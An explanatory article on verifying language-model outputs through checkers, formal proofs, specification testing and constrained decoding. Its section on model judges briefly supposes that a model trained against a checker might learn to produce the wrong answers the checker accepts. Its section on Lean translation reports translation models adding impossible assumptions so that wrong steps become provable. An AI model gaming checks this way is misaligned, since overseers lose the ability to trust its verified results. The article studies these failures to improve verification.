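# Checking language model outputs against a specification: rule checks, formal proofs and consistency tests

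## What can be checked about a model's output

Checking a language model's output against a specification means running a procedure that decides whether the output meets a written condition. A language model is a program that continues text. Its output may be prose, computer code, a mathematical proof, or a command for other software, such as a database query. People who rely on such output often don't read all of it. De Moura (2026) argues in *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* that once model-written code is good enough most of the time, reviewers stop looking carefully and errors stay in the code.

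There are three broad ways to check a model's output. A program can test the output itself, a prover can look for a mathematical proof that the output has the required property, or a questioner can ask the model several questions and see whether the answers agree. The first two need a written statement of what counts as correct. *SoK*, a survey of formal methods in fact-checking, states this requirement as "Verification presupposes a specification" (Kekatos, Nestoridis and colleagues, 2026).

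### How a model writes, and why its answers vary

A model works on tokens, each of which is a word, part of a word, or a single character. A typical vocabulary holds 50,000 to 200,000 tokens, according to *From Tokens To Agents*, a guide for researchers (Barolo, 2026). Given the text so far, the model computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary. A sampling routine draws one token and appends it to the text, and the process repeats until the routine draws a stop marker or reaches a length limit. In Barolo's example, after the words "The study found that", "participants" might have a probability of 8%, "women" 6% and "men" 5%, with the rest spread over thousands of other tokens. Two runs can draw different tokens at that point, and every later token depends on the earlier ones.

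A setting called temperature controls how random the choice of each token is. The software divides the model's raw score for each token by the temperature before turning the scores into probabilities, so a low value favours the most likely tokens and a high value evens out the odds. At temperature zero the software always takes the most likely token, but the output can still vary between runs because of randomness in the computing system, which *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) distinguishes from the randomness a designer chooses. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measured this system randomness on several Nvidia and Huawei processors and found that, at temperatures above zero, it shifts token probabilities enough to change the text substantially.

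*The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) points out that a model can give different, even contradictory, answers to the same question with nothing in the context to account for the difference. Each answer therefore needs its own check, even when the question is the same.

### Sorting a list

*Djinnlang* (2026), which describes a programming language built around specifications, calls sorting the canonical example for any specification language. In a real case from *Graph of Thoughts* (2023), a paper on a prompting method, a model gave five answers to a prompt asking it to sort the sixteen numbers [8, 7, 1, 1, 1, 1, 3, 3, 0, 9, 4, 1, 0, 2, 5, 1] in ascending order. One answer was correct. The other four were identical and had only fifteen numbers because they omitted one of the six 1s.

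A *specification* states what an output must satisfy, precisely enough for a procedure to test or prove it. Here it could be "the output is in ascending order, and every number occurs in it exactly as often as in the input". A *property* is one condition within a specification, such as "the output is in ascending order". All five answers have this property, but only one also contains every number exactly as often as the input does. A *checker* is a procedure that accepts or rejects an output for a given property. The checker for ascending order can be a few lines of code that goes through the list and rejects it if any number is smaller than the one before.

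A checker is *sound* if it accepts only outputs that have the property being checked, and *complete* if it accepts every output that has it. For example, a checker for whether lists are in order might test lists of up to 1,000 items correctly and reject every longer one. It is sound but not complete, because it rejects some ordered lists. A checker that looks only at the first ten items is complete, because it accepts every ordered list, but it is not sound, because it also accepts lists that are out of order after the tenth item.

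A *false acceptance* is a checker's approval of an output that lacks the property being checked. *Certification of Bilateral Patience Sort in Theorema and Rocq* (2026) tests whether two lists are rearrangements of each other by checking that every element in either list also occurs in the other. The paper offers this test only for lists without repeated elements. If a programmer overlooked that restriction and ran the test on the sixteen numbers, all four faulty lists would pass despite the missing 1, because each still contains another 1.

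Language models asked to sort a list return well-ordered lists of the wrong items often enough that order and membership need separate scores. *SortBench* (Herbold, 2025) tested seven models on lists of 2 to 256 items and scored both. On the basic tasks, Llama 3.1 averaged 0.989 out of 1 for order but 0.709 for keeping the original items, so a test for order alone would have missed most of its errors. When asked to sort number words alphabetically, the strongest model, o3-mini, often turned them into digits and sorted those instead. These models date from early 2025, but the need to check both properties doesn't depend on how strong a model is.

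### From one list to every list

If a model writes a sorting function instead of a sorted list, we can run the function on some lists and check the results, but a faulty function may still pass every test. In *AI Coding Benchmarks Need Proofs, Not Just Tests*, Amrollahi, Karimi and colleagues calculate the probability of this. If the function fails on a fraction ε of inputs and a tester draws k inputs independently at random, it passes every test with probability (1 − ε)^k. A function that fails on one input in 10,000 therefore has about a 90.5% chance of passing a thousand random tests. Well-chosen tests do better than random ones, but only against faults that someone anticipated.

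A proof can cover every input. It needs a *postcondition*, a statement of what must be true of a program's result whenever the program finishes; for sorting, "the returned list is in ascending order and is a rearrangement of the list supplied". Often a precondition goes with it, stating what the program may assume at the start. Gloeckle, Bakšys and colleagues (2026), in *WybeCoder*, a system in which models write code and proofs together, use the standard notation {P} C {Q}: if P holds before command C runs, Q holds afterwards. In the patience-sort paper the whole requirement on a sorting function f fits on one line:

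∀l, permutation(f(l), l) ∧ IsSorted(f(l))

A sorting function is correct if, for every list l, its result is sorted and is a permutation of l. No finite set of tests can establish that this holds for every list.

Two kinds of software produce most of the proofs. One is the *SMT solver*, which tries to determine whether a set of logical and arithmetical constraints can all be true together, but can't always reach an answer. SMT stands for "satisfiability modulo theories". *Satisfiability Modulo Theories*, by Barrett and Tinelli, defines the problem as whether a logical formula is satisfiable with respect to some background theory, such as arithmetic. To prove a claim, one uses the solver to show that no counterexample exists. Given a ≤ b, b ≤ c and a > c, the solver finds that no such numbers exist, which proves that comparing neighbours is enough to check that three items are in order. Z3,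 a widely used solver from Microsoft Research, returns "sat", "unsat" or "unknown", and Mintlify's *SMT Solving* lists timeouts and resource limits among the reasons for "unknown".

A *proof assistant* is software, such as Lean or Rocq, that mechanically checks every step of a formal proof. If a proof that f sorts every list omits the empty list, the software rejects it. A small core, called the kernel, determines whether a proof is accepted. De Moura, who designed Lean, wants the kernel to be a few thousand lines, short enough for people to audit in full, so that nobody has to trust the model that wrote the proof.

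The *trusted base* is everything that must be right for a passed check to show that the output is correct. For a proved sorting function, it includes the kernel, the compiler that turns the function into machine instructions, and the specification. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* warns that Lean can establish that a statement has a proof, but not that it is the statement somebody intended. Even a specification for sorting can be too weak. One in *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (2026) requires only that the output have as many elements as the input, so a list of zeros of the same length would satisfy it.

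### Asking twice

A *consistency check* tests whether a model's answers agree with one another, which doesn't require knowing the right answer. For the sixteen numbers, a user could send the same prompt twice, shuffle the input between attempts, or ask for descending order and reverse the reply. The correct list is the same in every case, so if two lists differ, at least one is wrong.

Agreement between answers proves much less. Four of the five answers in *Graph of Thoughts* are the same wrong list, which is missing a 1. Of the ten possible pairs of answers, six therefore agree and are wrong, and the other four disagree. A majority vote would have chosen the wrong list. Sorting doesn't need a consistency check, because a direct test is very easy to run. Consistency checks are more useful for questions that have no such test, such as the cause of a historical event.

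### Three things "verified" may mean

A developer who says that a model's sorting is "verified" may be making any of three claims.

One claim that can be checked is that a particular output has the property. If a sound checker passes a list, that list has the property, but the result doesn't show whether other lists do.

Another checkable claim is that a particular program has a given property on all inputs. Establishing this takes a proof, or a test of every possible input if there are few enough. The result doesn't extend to the model that wrote the program. If a user has a sorting function that has been proved correct, but pastes a list into the chat and asks the model to sort it, the model generates a new answer that the proof doesn't cover.

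The remaining claim is that *this model's outputs have the property at some rate*. Benchmark scores are claims of this kind, and so is the "safe success rate" for models that take actions. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the share of tasks that the model completes correctly with a plan that also satisfies a stated safety property. A rate applies only to the mix of tasks, the model and the settings that were tested. One correct list in five is also a rate, but five outputs from one input are far too few to judge the model by.

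A model's average accuracy is weak evidence about whether a particular answer is correct. *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a student, Bob, who asks a model an algebra question and gets the answer 42. Bob knows that the model scores 90% on algebra benchmarks, but that score is an average over many questions and doesn't guarantee that 42 is correct.

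Their remedy is to have the model prove its answer to a checker whose guarantee holds for each input. The checker may use randomness, so they define soundness to mean that, for every input and every wrong answer, the checker accepts with probability at most s, whatever the model does to persuade it. They call s the soundness error, and a checker that is sound in the strict sense has s = 0. This definition also gives a lower bound on how often the model is correct. Wrong answers that the checker accepts make up at most s of all answers, so if it accepts a fraction β of the model's answers, at least β − s of all answers are correct. For example, if the checker accepts 95% of answers and s is 1%, at least 94% of all answers are correct.

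The bound has to hold for each wrong answer separately. Developers usually report the average accuracy of a checker that is itself a language model, but *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) objects that an average can hide systematic failures. Models acting as judges agree well with people overall, yet they favour some answers for their length or position. A judge that is right 99% of the time could still accept every wrong answer of one particular kind, and a model trained to pass its checks might learn to produce that kind.

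### Why checking often costs less than producing

Checking an answer can take less work than finding it. Sixteen distinct numbers can be arranged in about 21 trillion orders, and a comparison between two of them at best halves the possibilities, so any method that sorts by comparing needs at least 45 comparisons in the worst case. Checking that a finished list is in order takes 15, plus a tally to confirm that nothing is missing. The difference is modest for sorting but enormous for a task like finding the two prime factors of a very large number, where the check is a single multiplication.

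Proofs are also much harder to find than to check. Kleppmann (2025) notes in *Prediction* that seL4, an operating-system core of 8,700 lines of code, took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof to verify. Models can now do some of that work, but it can still be heavy. Gloeckle and colleagues got a verified Heapsort, a fairly intricate sorting method, only after splitting it by hand into three parts, and the proof then took 357 model-driven subagents. With Quicksort and Mergesort, one of the three parts remained unproved. Once a proof exists, though, a proof assistant can check it without repeating the search.

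The definition by Amit and colleagues requires a checker to be more efficient than the honest prover, since otherwise the checker could do the computation itself and ignore the prover's answer. For some properties, such as whether a delivery route is the shortest possible, nobody knows a check that is fast in all cases, although checking that the route visits every address is easy.

### What no procedure can decide

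No program can take any other program and any specification and always decide correctly whether the program satisfies the specification. Amrollahi and colleagues trace this limit to two results. Turing proved in 1937 that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it eventually halts. Rice extended this in 1953 to every non-trivial property of what programs do, meaning every behavioural property that some programs have and others lack.

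No program can decide for every function whether it sorts lists correctly, because it could then also decide whether any program A halts on an input i, which Turing showed to be impossible in general. Given A and i, we can write a function T that receives a list, runs A on i, discards the result, and then sorts the list correctly. T sorts every list if A halts on i and never returns if A runs forever, so judging whether T sorts correctly would tell us whether A halts. Leaving termination out of the specification doesn't help. A postcondition covers only runs that finish, but we can change T to return a scrambled list instead, so that it violates the postcondition exactly when A halts on i.

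None of this affects the check on a single list, which is finite, so a program can read all of it. Some programs can also be verified, as long as the checker doesn't have to reach a verdict on every program. A proof assistant checks the steps of a submitted proof that a particular function f sorts, and whoever submits the proof has the harder task of finding it. The method is sound, meaning that an accepted proof establishes the property. It is also incomplete, because some correct programs have no proof within the chosen logic, or none that anyone finds in the time available. A failed search therefore leaves open whether the function is faulty or merely hard to prove correct.

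## Writing the specification and testing whether it says what was meant

Before anyone can check an output, someone has to choose the properties it must have, write them in a form software can use, and test whether the written specification matches the intention. Language models now do much of this writing, usually by translating a request from ordinary language.

### Forms of specification

A data format specifies the shape of an output, such as a list of sixteen whole numbers or a record with a name, a date and an amount. Software can enforce a format easily, but a format doesn't relate the output to the input. In the sorting task, sixteen zeros would have the right format whatever numbers were to be sorted.

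A predicate is a condition that is either true or false of given values. It can relate the output to the input, for example "the output is a rearrangement of the input". A program can usually compute whether it holds for particular values, unless the predicate ranges over infinitely many values, as "no larger whole number has this property" does.

A postcondition is a condition that must hold whenever a program starts from a permitted input and finishes. *How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a function that sorts only the elements at positions 0, 3, 6 and so on. Its postcondition has three clauses: the output is a rearrangement of the input, the elements at all other positions stay where they were, and the elements at the sorted positions ascend. Without the first clause, a function that turned [9, 1, 2, 4,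 5, 6, 0] into [0, 1, 2, 0, 5, 6, 0] would satisfy the postcondition. Such a postcondition covers only the relation between input and output, and the paper deliberately leaves out runtime errors and memory use.

If a model takes actions, the specification may have to restrict their order. Dantas and colleagues use the example that authentication must precede data access, and they express such rules in temporal logic, which adds operators for time to ordinary logic. One way to write this rule is

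¬access W authenticate

No access happens until authentication does. The W stands for "weak until", which also allows authentication never to happen, as long as access never happens either. A plan with no actions therefore satisfies the rule, so the specification also needs a goal. The rule can refer only to events that the designer has named, so it doesn't cover an agent reaching the data by a route that doesn't count as "access".

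A theorem statement consists of assumptions and a conclusion. In the statement a > b, b > c ⊢ a > c, where a, b and c are real numbers, the turnstile (⊢) means that the conclusion after it follows from the assumptions before it. Theorem statements can express any claim whose terms the author can define, including claims about infinitely many objects that no finite set of tests could settle. But somebody has to find a proof, and the statement's meaning depends on definitions that may fill many other files.

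Whatever form the specification takes, its author has to decide which properties matter. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026), a post for the company Runtime Verification, lists some of these decisions for a queue that several processes share: whether items must leave in the order they arrived, whether the system can run out of memory, and which operations can't be interrupted. A proof that assumes unlimited memory doesn't cover what happens when the queue runs out of memory.

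### Translating from ordinary language

A translated specification may be too weak, so that wrong outputs satisfy it, or too strong, so that it excludes correct ones. It may also describe a different task. In each case it can still be well formed, so the software that reads it reports no error.

In PDDL (Planning Domain Definition Language), a user lists the objects in a problem, the initial state and the goal, and a separate program called a planner looks for actions that reach the goal. If the description gets the initial state or the goal wrong, the planner may correctly solve the wrong task. Dantas and colleagues report that on one benchmark only 24.8% to 34.2% of model translations into PDDL had the right meaning. The lower figure comes from *Planetarium* (2024), in which 94.4% of GPT-4o's descriptions appeared valid.

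The gap persists in models newer than GPT-4o. In *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation*, Rosa, Santos and colleagues (2026) accepted a translation only if it parsed, fitted the planning domain, led to a valid plan and satisfied a second model acting as critic. With GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, acceptance was often high, but agreement with the reference descriptions varied more. Some of those disagreements may be harmless, because one of the comparisons matches individual facts and would count an equivalent description that used different terms as a mismatch.

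For program specifications, Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues (2026), in *Verus-SpecGym*, gave models 581 problems from the programming-contest site Codeforces and asked for preconditions and postconditions in Verus, a verifier for the language Rust. They used four kinds of test: valid inputs, invalid inputs, right outputs and wrong outputs. Their illustration is a program that finds the first position of a number in a sorted list, counting from 0, or returns −1 if the number is absent. Each of these faulty specifications fails a different kind of test:

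- A precondition that requires every number to be larger than the last rejects the valid list [10, 20, 20, 20, 30].
- A precondition that checks only the length accepts the unsorted list [3, 2, 3].
- A postcondition that requires a position in the list rejects the correct answer −1 when the program looks for 24.
- A postcondition that accepts any position holding a 20 accepts 3, although the first 20 is at position 1.

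The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, wrote specifications that passed every test for 77.8% of the problems, and the other leading models did so for 51.1% to 57.8%. These rates are probably too high, because adding more tests steadily lowered them. Some of the most useful tests were "hacks", inputs that human competitors had designed to break each other's programs.

Writing the specification can be harder for a model than writing the program. In *VeriContest* (Xie, Pawagi and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.5 wrote correct code for 97.51% of problems but adequate specifications for only 57.16%. Yang and colleagues report a best score of 28.05%, but their method requires a model to prove that each specification accepts the right outputs. The best prover managed this for only 30.49% of specifications written by experts, so the low score reflects the difficulty of the proofs as well as the quality of the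 specifications.

A specification derived from existing code can also repeat the code's errors. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) examined cases in which a verifier would accept a faulty program against a specification that a model had written for it. In more than half of these cases, the bug had misled the model into specifying the faulty behaviour; for GPT-5.5, the share was 81.82%. A model can also write a specification that doesn't reflect the code. Tolmach and Klaus describe a test in which researchers asked Claude for a formal description of how Etcd, a data store, implements a protocol called Raft. Claude returned essentially the description in the original Raft paper, which passed every check but had little to do with Etcd's code.

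### Running a postcondition against tests

Lahiri (2024) points out in *Evaluating LLM-driven User-Intent Formalization for Verification-Aware Languages* that no algorithm can confirm that a specification matches what its user meant, because the intention exists only in informal language. But tests can show a mismatch if someone knows which outputs are right and wrong for particular inputs.

While assembling their benchmark of 1,006 problems, Xie and colleagues built Post2Exe, a tool that translates a postcondition into an ordinary program that takes an input and an output and returns true or false. They ran these programs on valid inputs paired with wrong outputs, which they got mainly by introducing errors into correct code and recording its outputs. A postcondition that accepts a wrong output is too weak.

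The tool could convert 85% of the postconditions and found 60 that were too weak, although experts had already reviewed the specifications. One was for a program that should return the first and last positions of a number in a sorted list, or −1 for both if the number is absent. The postcondition didn't require each position to be −1 or non-negative, so it accepted [−9, −8].

Lahiri found similar gaps with a technique that also works for postconditions that a program can't run. It uses a verifier to prove that the postcondition holds for one specific input and output. For a method that returns the elements two lists share, GPT-4 had written a postcondition requiring every returned element to occur in both lists, with no repeats. Given [3, 4, 5, 6] and [5, 7, 4, 10], the answer should contain 4 and 5, but [4] also satisfies the postcondition, which doesn't require the method to return every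 shared element. Human reviewers had given this specification their highest rating, but it needed "if and only if" in place of "implies".

A specification that passes such tests may still be wrong. *VerusEval* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examined 7,081 programs that Verus had accepted along with model-written specifications, many of them from older models such as GPT-4o. Tests on specific inputs and outputs exposed a fault in 23.6% of the specifications. Of those that passed every available test, Verus could prove 63.2% equivalent to a reference specification. The rest may not all be wrong, since a failed proof attempt doesn't show that the two specifications differ. Wang and colleagues therefore also altered specifications they knew to be equivalent to the reference. The tests caught 334 of the 415 weakened postconditions, or about four in five.

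The tests and references can contain errors too. Wang and colleagues picked out 61 suspicious reference specifications from 762 and judged 36 of them probably defective. In the data that Lahiri used, the expected cube of 5 was 25 instead of 125.

Papers on this subject use "sound" and "complete" in conflicting ways, so readers need to check which definitions a paper uses. Agarwal and colleagues call a specification sound if it admits only correct behaviour, which matches the usual meaning for a checker. Xie and colleagues call it sound if every correct solution satisfies it, and complete if no incorrect solution does.

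### Three levels of "verified" code

Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, argue that a single verification rate hides three separate questions:

- A. Did the verifier accept the program?
- B. Does the program's postcondition refer to the written specification?
- C. Does that specification capture what the user wanted?

They asked B only about programs that passed A, and C only about programs that passed B.

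Their experiments use Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. A Dafny programmer writes a postcondition after the word "ensures", and the specification can be in a separate file that defines named predicates. To answer B, a short program checks whether at least one "ensures" clause mentions a predicate or function from that file. This takes less than ten milliseconds per component.

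The first experiment reproduced a system by Li and colleagues (2025) in which a model writes Dafny code that other software converts to Python. It used Claude Opus 4.7 and drew ten samples for each of the 164 short exercises in the HumanEval benchmark. Dafny accepted 99.1% of the 1,640 samples. Only 5.3% of the accepted samples had any postcondition, and only 1.9% had one that referred to the specification. On two other benchmarks, 2.7% and 2.3% of accepted samples had a postcondition that referred to the specification.

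The likely reason is that the worked example in the prompt, which Vempaty and colleagues copied from the original system, shows a method without a postcondition. The method is followed by test cases that Dafny assumes to be true during verification and checks only when the program runs. So for most samples, Dafny's acceptance showed only that the code was well formed and would terminate. Most of the programs did work, but the evidence for this comes from HumanEval's basic tests, which 92.6% of all samples passed.

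Vempaty and colleagues warn against treating the other 98.1% as empty proofs. A clause such as "ensures r == 2*x" fails check B because it doesn't mention the specification file, even though it states a real property. A named predicate that is always true passes the check. The more reliable figure is the 94.7% of accepted samples that had no postcondition, because Dafny had no general claim about the program's result to prove in those samples.

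The second experiment used the team's own system, VCG, which rejects any component that fails check B and converts the rest to Rust. Among fully verified samples, 124 of 1,080 (11.48%) failed hidden tests on one benchmark, and 229 of 1,545 (14.82%) failed them on the LeetCode problems from VeriContest. These failures could have come from inadequate specifications, the conversion to Rust, the code that connects the program to the tests, or mistakes in the tests. The experiment doesn't separate these causes.

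Of the 1,316 verified LeetCode samples whose programs passed the hidden tests, only 535 (40.7%) also passed further checks on their preconditions and postconditions, including Post2Exe.

A function that should return the largest number in a list shows how a program can pass A and B and fail C. The specification defines a predicate called MaxCorrect, and the postcondition refers to it. But MaxCorrect only requires the result to be at least 0. Given [5, 3, 7], the program returns 0, the postcondition holds, and Dafny accepts the program. A test that pairs [5, 3, 7] with the wrong answer 0 exposes the error, because the postcondition should reject that pair and doesn't. The same condition is too strong for other lists. The largest number in [−5, −3, −7] is −3, which it rejects. An adequate postcondition is

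result ∈ nums ∧ ∀x ∈ nums, x ≤ result

together with a precondition that the list isn't empty. The first half alone would allow 3 as the answer for [5, 3, 7], and the second half alone would allow 100.

### Stating a theorem

The mathematician Kevin Buzzard runs the blog Xena, which explains Lean to other mathematicians. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) includes a definition that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem:

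∀ a b c n : ℕ, n ≥ 3 → a^n + b^n ≠ c^n

Lean accepts this as a well-formed statement, but it is false because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. The real theorem requires a, b and c to be positive. People would soon notice this mistake because nobody could prove the statement. Mistakes that make a statement easier to prove are more dangerous.

*FaithformBench* (Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues, 2026) looked for such mistakes by introducing errors into correct steps of mathematical reasoning, asking models to translate the altered steps into Lean, and trying to prove or refute the translations. One altered step was "3^x = 5, so 3^(x+2) = 51", where the correct value is 45. Kimina, a model trained for this kind of translation, declared x to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3^x = 5, so any conclusion follows from that assumption, including the wrong one.

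Cornish and colleagues call this silent correction. All four specialised translation models did it often, and the ones best at translating correct steps did it most. General-purpose models such as Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.2 did it much less.

Newer models make far fewer translation errors on textbook mathematics. *Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues, 2026) tested translation on 227 university-level statements. A GPT-5.2 agent that could search and get feedback from Lean produced well-formed statements for 87.2% of them, but two judging models accepted only 57.7% as faithful. Human reviewers confirmed errors in 54 of the 67 rejected translations. When GPT-5.2 was the only judge, it accepted 83% of the translations by GPT-6 Astra and by Claude Opus 5.5, and a closer review attributed only 4 of their 54 rejections to translation errors. Claude Opus 5.5 was one of the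 two reviewers, which weakens that result somewhat.

A formal statement may faithfully express a theorem other than the one a reader expects. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, many with Lean code. Buzzard counts 290 theorems that come with code. In about 38 cases the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI never claimed that it did. In one of these papers OpenAI claims a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in the Lean code is only the paper's Corollary 5.4. A reader who takes "checked in Lean" to cover the conjecture is mistaken, and compiling and re-checking the code can't reveal the mistake.

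### When the formal proof departs from the written one

A formal proof may also differ from the written proof it came from. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) distinguishes two tasks that are both called autoformalisation, the machine translation of ordinary mathematical language into a formal language. In one, a model receives a correctly formalised theorem and a written proof, and must produce a proof that Lean accepts. In the other, it must translate a whole text faithfully, including the definitions and the argument. Success at the first task doesn't show whether the written proof is correct, because the model can repair or replace any step.

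They demonstrate this with the claim that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative for x ≥ −1. They gave GPT-6 Astra a faulty proof based on the factorisation (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is wrong because at x = 0 it equals −1 while the polynomial equals 1. The model returned a valid Lean proof based on the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1), so the theorem was proved even though the user's proof was wrong.

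Their main case is OpenAI's proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can blow up in finite time. One lemma in the paper bounds the first m derivatives of a function using m + 4 derivatives of another. The closest Lean version needs m + 5, so it is weaker. Elsewhere the paper and the Lean code reach different bounds by different arguments.

None of this makes the formally proved theorem false. If the weaker lemma is enough for the rest of the Lean proof, the theorem still follows. Bastounis and colleagues accept this, writing that the Lean code "merely tells us that the theorem is correct", and they don't claim that the written proof contains an error. Their objection applies to people who want something other than the theorem. A mathematician who wants to use the lemma with m + 4 derivatives has no machine-checked proof of it, and a student can't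 infer from the Lean code that the published explanation is right. *Does the Proof Prove It That Way?* (2026) tries to address this by matching each step of the formal proof to a step of the written one.

Bastounis and colleagues also argue that no program can translate every mathematical text faithfully. Suppose a textbook defines n as the smallest natural number for which a certain equation has no solution in natural numbers, sets r = 1/(n + 1), and remarks that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1. If the equation has a solution for every value of n, then no such n exists and the remark doesn't refer to any number. No algorithm can decide for every equation whether such an n exists, even with a device that solves the halting problem.

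A model could still produce Lean code that compiles. For the equation x₁ + x₂ = n, which always has the solution (n, 0), a standard Lean function returns 0 as the smallest element of an empty set. The code then sets r = 1 and proves the identity without any warning.

Like Rice's theorem, this limit applies to a procedure that must handle every case. It doesn't show that any particular translation is wrong, and it gives no reason to think that human translators could decide every case either. A translator can also write "such an n exists" as an explicit assumption, which a reader can question. The example is more useful as a warning about default values in definitions.

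A faulty statement does more damage than a changed argument. In spring 2026 Meta announced that it had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean. Meta claimed to have formalised 56% of the target statements in one of the books, but Bastounis and colleagues quote a Lean user who examined it and found no formalised statement without a fatal error. Other AI systems had done most of the checking for faithfulness.

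### Testing a specification before relying on it

The first step is to collect examples from the requirement, not from the code under test. These should include valid and invalid inputs, with the valid ones paired with right and wrong outputs. The most useful wrong outputs are near misses, such as a sorted list that has lost one of several equal numbers. If the postcondition can run as a program, the tester can run it on every pair; otherwise, a verifier can try to prove it for those values. If the verifier proves the postcondition for a wrong output, the postcondition is too weak. A failed proof for a right output may only mean that the verifier wasn't strong enough.

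The next step is to check whether the specification accepts trivial solutions, such as a program that always returns 0, one that returns its input unchanged, one that returns an empty list, or an agent that does nothing. An empty list, for example, satisfies the faulty postcondition for shared elements because it contains no element that could break the rule. Wang and colleagues also use the verifier to try to prove that the precondition is never true or that the postcondition is always true. At least one of these held for 104 of the 7,081 accepted programs. The test takes little effort but catches only the crudest faults.

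One test of a formally stated theorem is whether all its assumptions hold in at least one case. The mistranslated step about 3^x = 5 fails this test. Running a prover on the opposite statement also helps, and would have exposed the misstated Fermat theorem. *AI-Assisted Auto-formalization for Trustworthy Scientific Computing* (2026) includes instructions for a model that list other faults to look for: a missing or altered assumption, a claim about every member of an empty collection, a weaker corollary in place of the theorem, and a definition that makes the conclusion true automatically. Under these instructions, the model must leave a proof unfinished if it can complete it only by changing the statement.

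Finally, a person who understands the requirement should read the specification clause by clause, including the definitions behind it. A second model can help find suspicious passages but can't replace the reader. Agarwal and colleagues found that a model acting as judge missed 26% of the faults that their tests caught. Human readers miss things too, as the postcondition for shared elements shows, so they should consult the test results as they read.

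In Lean, reading the definitions means following each name in the statement back to a library that experts have already checked, which can take longer than reading the theorem. In 2026 the company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups. The theorem's statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions outside Lean's main mathematical library. Buzzard has yet to meet anyone who claims to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the 26 exceptional cases in the classification. He considers the proof itself the best evidence that the statement is right. That is reasonable up to a point. Leaving a group off the list would make the theorem false and so impossible to prove, but a definition that let in too many groups would make it easier to prove.

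## Restricting what the model can write: constrained decoding

When a specification concerns only the form of an output, software can enforce it while the model is writing. At each step, constrained decoding blocks every token that could not lead to a permitted output. Developers use it mainly for text that another program will read, such as database queries, code, and records in JSON, a common format for named fields and nested lists.

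### Masking tokens

A grammar defines the permitted outputs through a set of rules for building text from smaller pieces. For example, one rule could define a number as one or more digits, and another could define a list as an opening bracket, one or more numbers separated by commas, and a closing bracket. Most tools use context-free grammars, in which the rule for a piece is the same wherever that piece occurs. These grammars can describe brackets nested to any depth, which JSON and programming languages need.

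Suppose a model is writing a list under this grammar and has got as far as "[8, 7". Each further token takes four steps:

1. A parser, a program that reads text according to a grammar, works out where the text stands. Here it is inside a number in an open list.
2. The software finds every token that would leave the text as the beginning of some permitted output. Digits, a comma and a closing bracket qualify, but the word "and" doesn't.
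3. The software sets the probability of all other tokens to zero (masking) and rescales the rest to add up to 1. If the model gave the comma 50%, the closing bracket 30% and "and" 20%, the comma now has 62.5% and the bracket 37.5%.
4. The sampling routine draws a token and the parser moves on. The stop marker is available only when the text is already a complete permitted output.

Let p(t | x) be the model's probability for token t after text x, and V(x) the set of tokens permitted at that point. The masked distribution is

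q(t | x) = p(t | x) / Σ_{u ∈ V(x)} p(u | x) for t in V(x), and 0 for every other token.

Alpay and Senturk (2026), in *Attention Meets Reachability*, prove that every output ending with the stop marker has the permitted form. After each step, the text so far is the start of some permitted output, and the model can stop only when the text is complete. Masking therefore guarantees that a finished output fits the grammar, as long as the grammar and the parser are correct.

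Output that follows a grammar can still have the wrong content. In *Stay Within Your Bounds* (Collura, Tit and colleagues, 2026), three small models wrote database queries constrained by a grammar. Every query was well formed, but 37% to 49% of them, depending on the model, returned the wrong result. *The Constraint Tax* (2026) calls this "wrong answer, valid schema", where a schema describes the fields a record must have. A program that reads such a record gets no error to signal that the answer is wrong.

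A context-free grammar also cannot express some formal rules. For example, TOML, a format for configuration files, forbids two conflicting entries for the same key. Biagiola, Cesario and colleagues (2026) tested the model Qwen-2.5-32B on TOML in *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation*. Without constraints, 102 of the 1,000 files it wrote (10.2%) were invalid, and 66 of those had conflicting keys. With the full TOML grammar enforced, 6.6% of its files were still invalid.

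### Token limits and token boundaries

The guarantee covers only finished outputs. If generation reaches its length limit first, the result is the beginning of a permitted output, such as a list with no closing bracket. In tests by Collura and colleagues with a limit of 120 tokens, four widely used masking tools produced readable JSON in 88% to 96% of cases. Raising the limit only partly solves this. At 4,096 tokens, the share of outputs that matched the required schema was hardly higher, even where all the output was readable JSON. The mask allows the model to open another nested list but does not steer it towards closing the ones it has opened.

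Their own method, SWYB, estimates beforehand how many tokens are needed to finish the output from each position in the grammar. During generation, it discards any token that would leave too little room to finish. If SWYB can't confirm at the start that a complete output will fit within the limit, it reports this instead of returning a fragment. All its JSON outputs were valid and matched their schemas. On Llama-3.1-8B, it took about 4 seconds per JSON output, compared with 1.6 seconds for the masking tool XGrammar. Preparing the estimates for SQL, the database query language, took 3 hours 40 minutes.

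Another difficulty is that a model's tokens don't line up with the symbols of a grammar, since a token may hold only part of a symbol. If a grammar has the operators "bvand", "bvlshr" and "bvor", and the model writes the tokens "b" and "v", the parser can't advance until the model has written a whole operator. The software therefore keeps a second record, the lexer state, of which symbols still fit the characters written so far.

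A token may also span two pieces of a program. *Correctness-Guaranteed Code Generation via Constrained Decoding* (Li, Rahili and Zhao, 2025) gives the example of "({", whose first character ends one piece and whose second begins the next. Its remedy, token healing, removes the token but keeps the part that fits, here "(", and requires the first token of the next piece to start with it. The model can then choose "({" again if the brace is allowed there.

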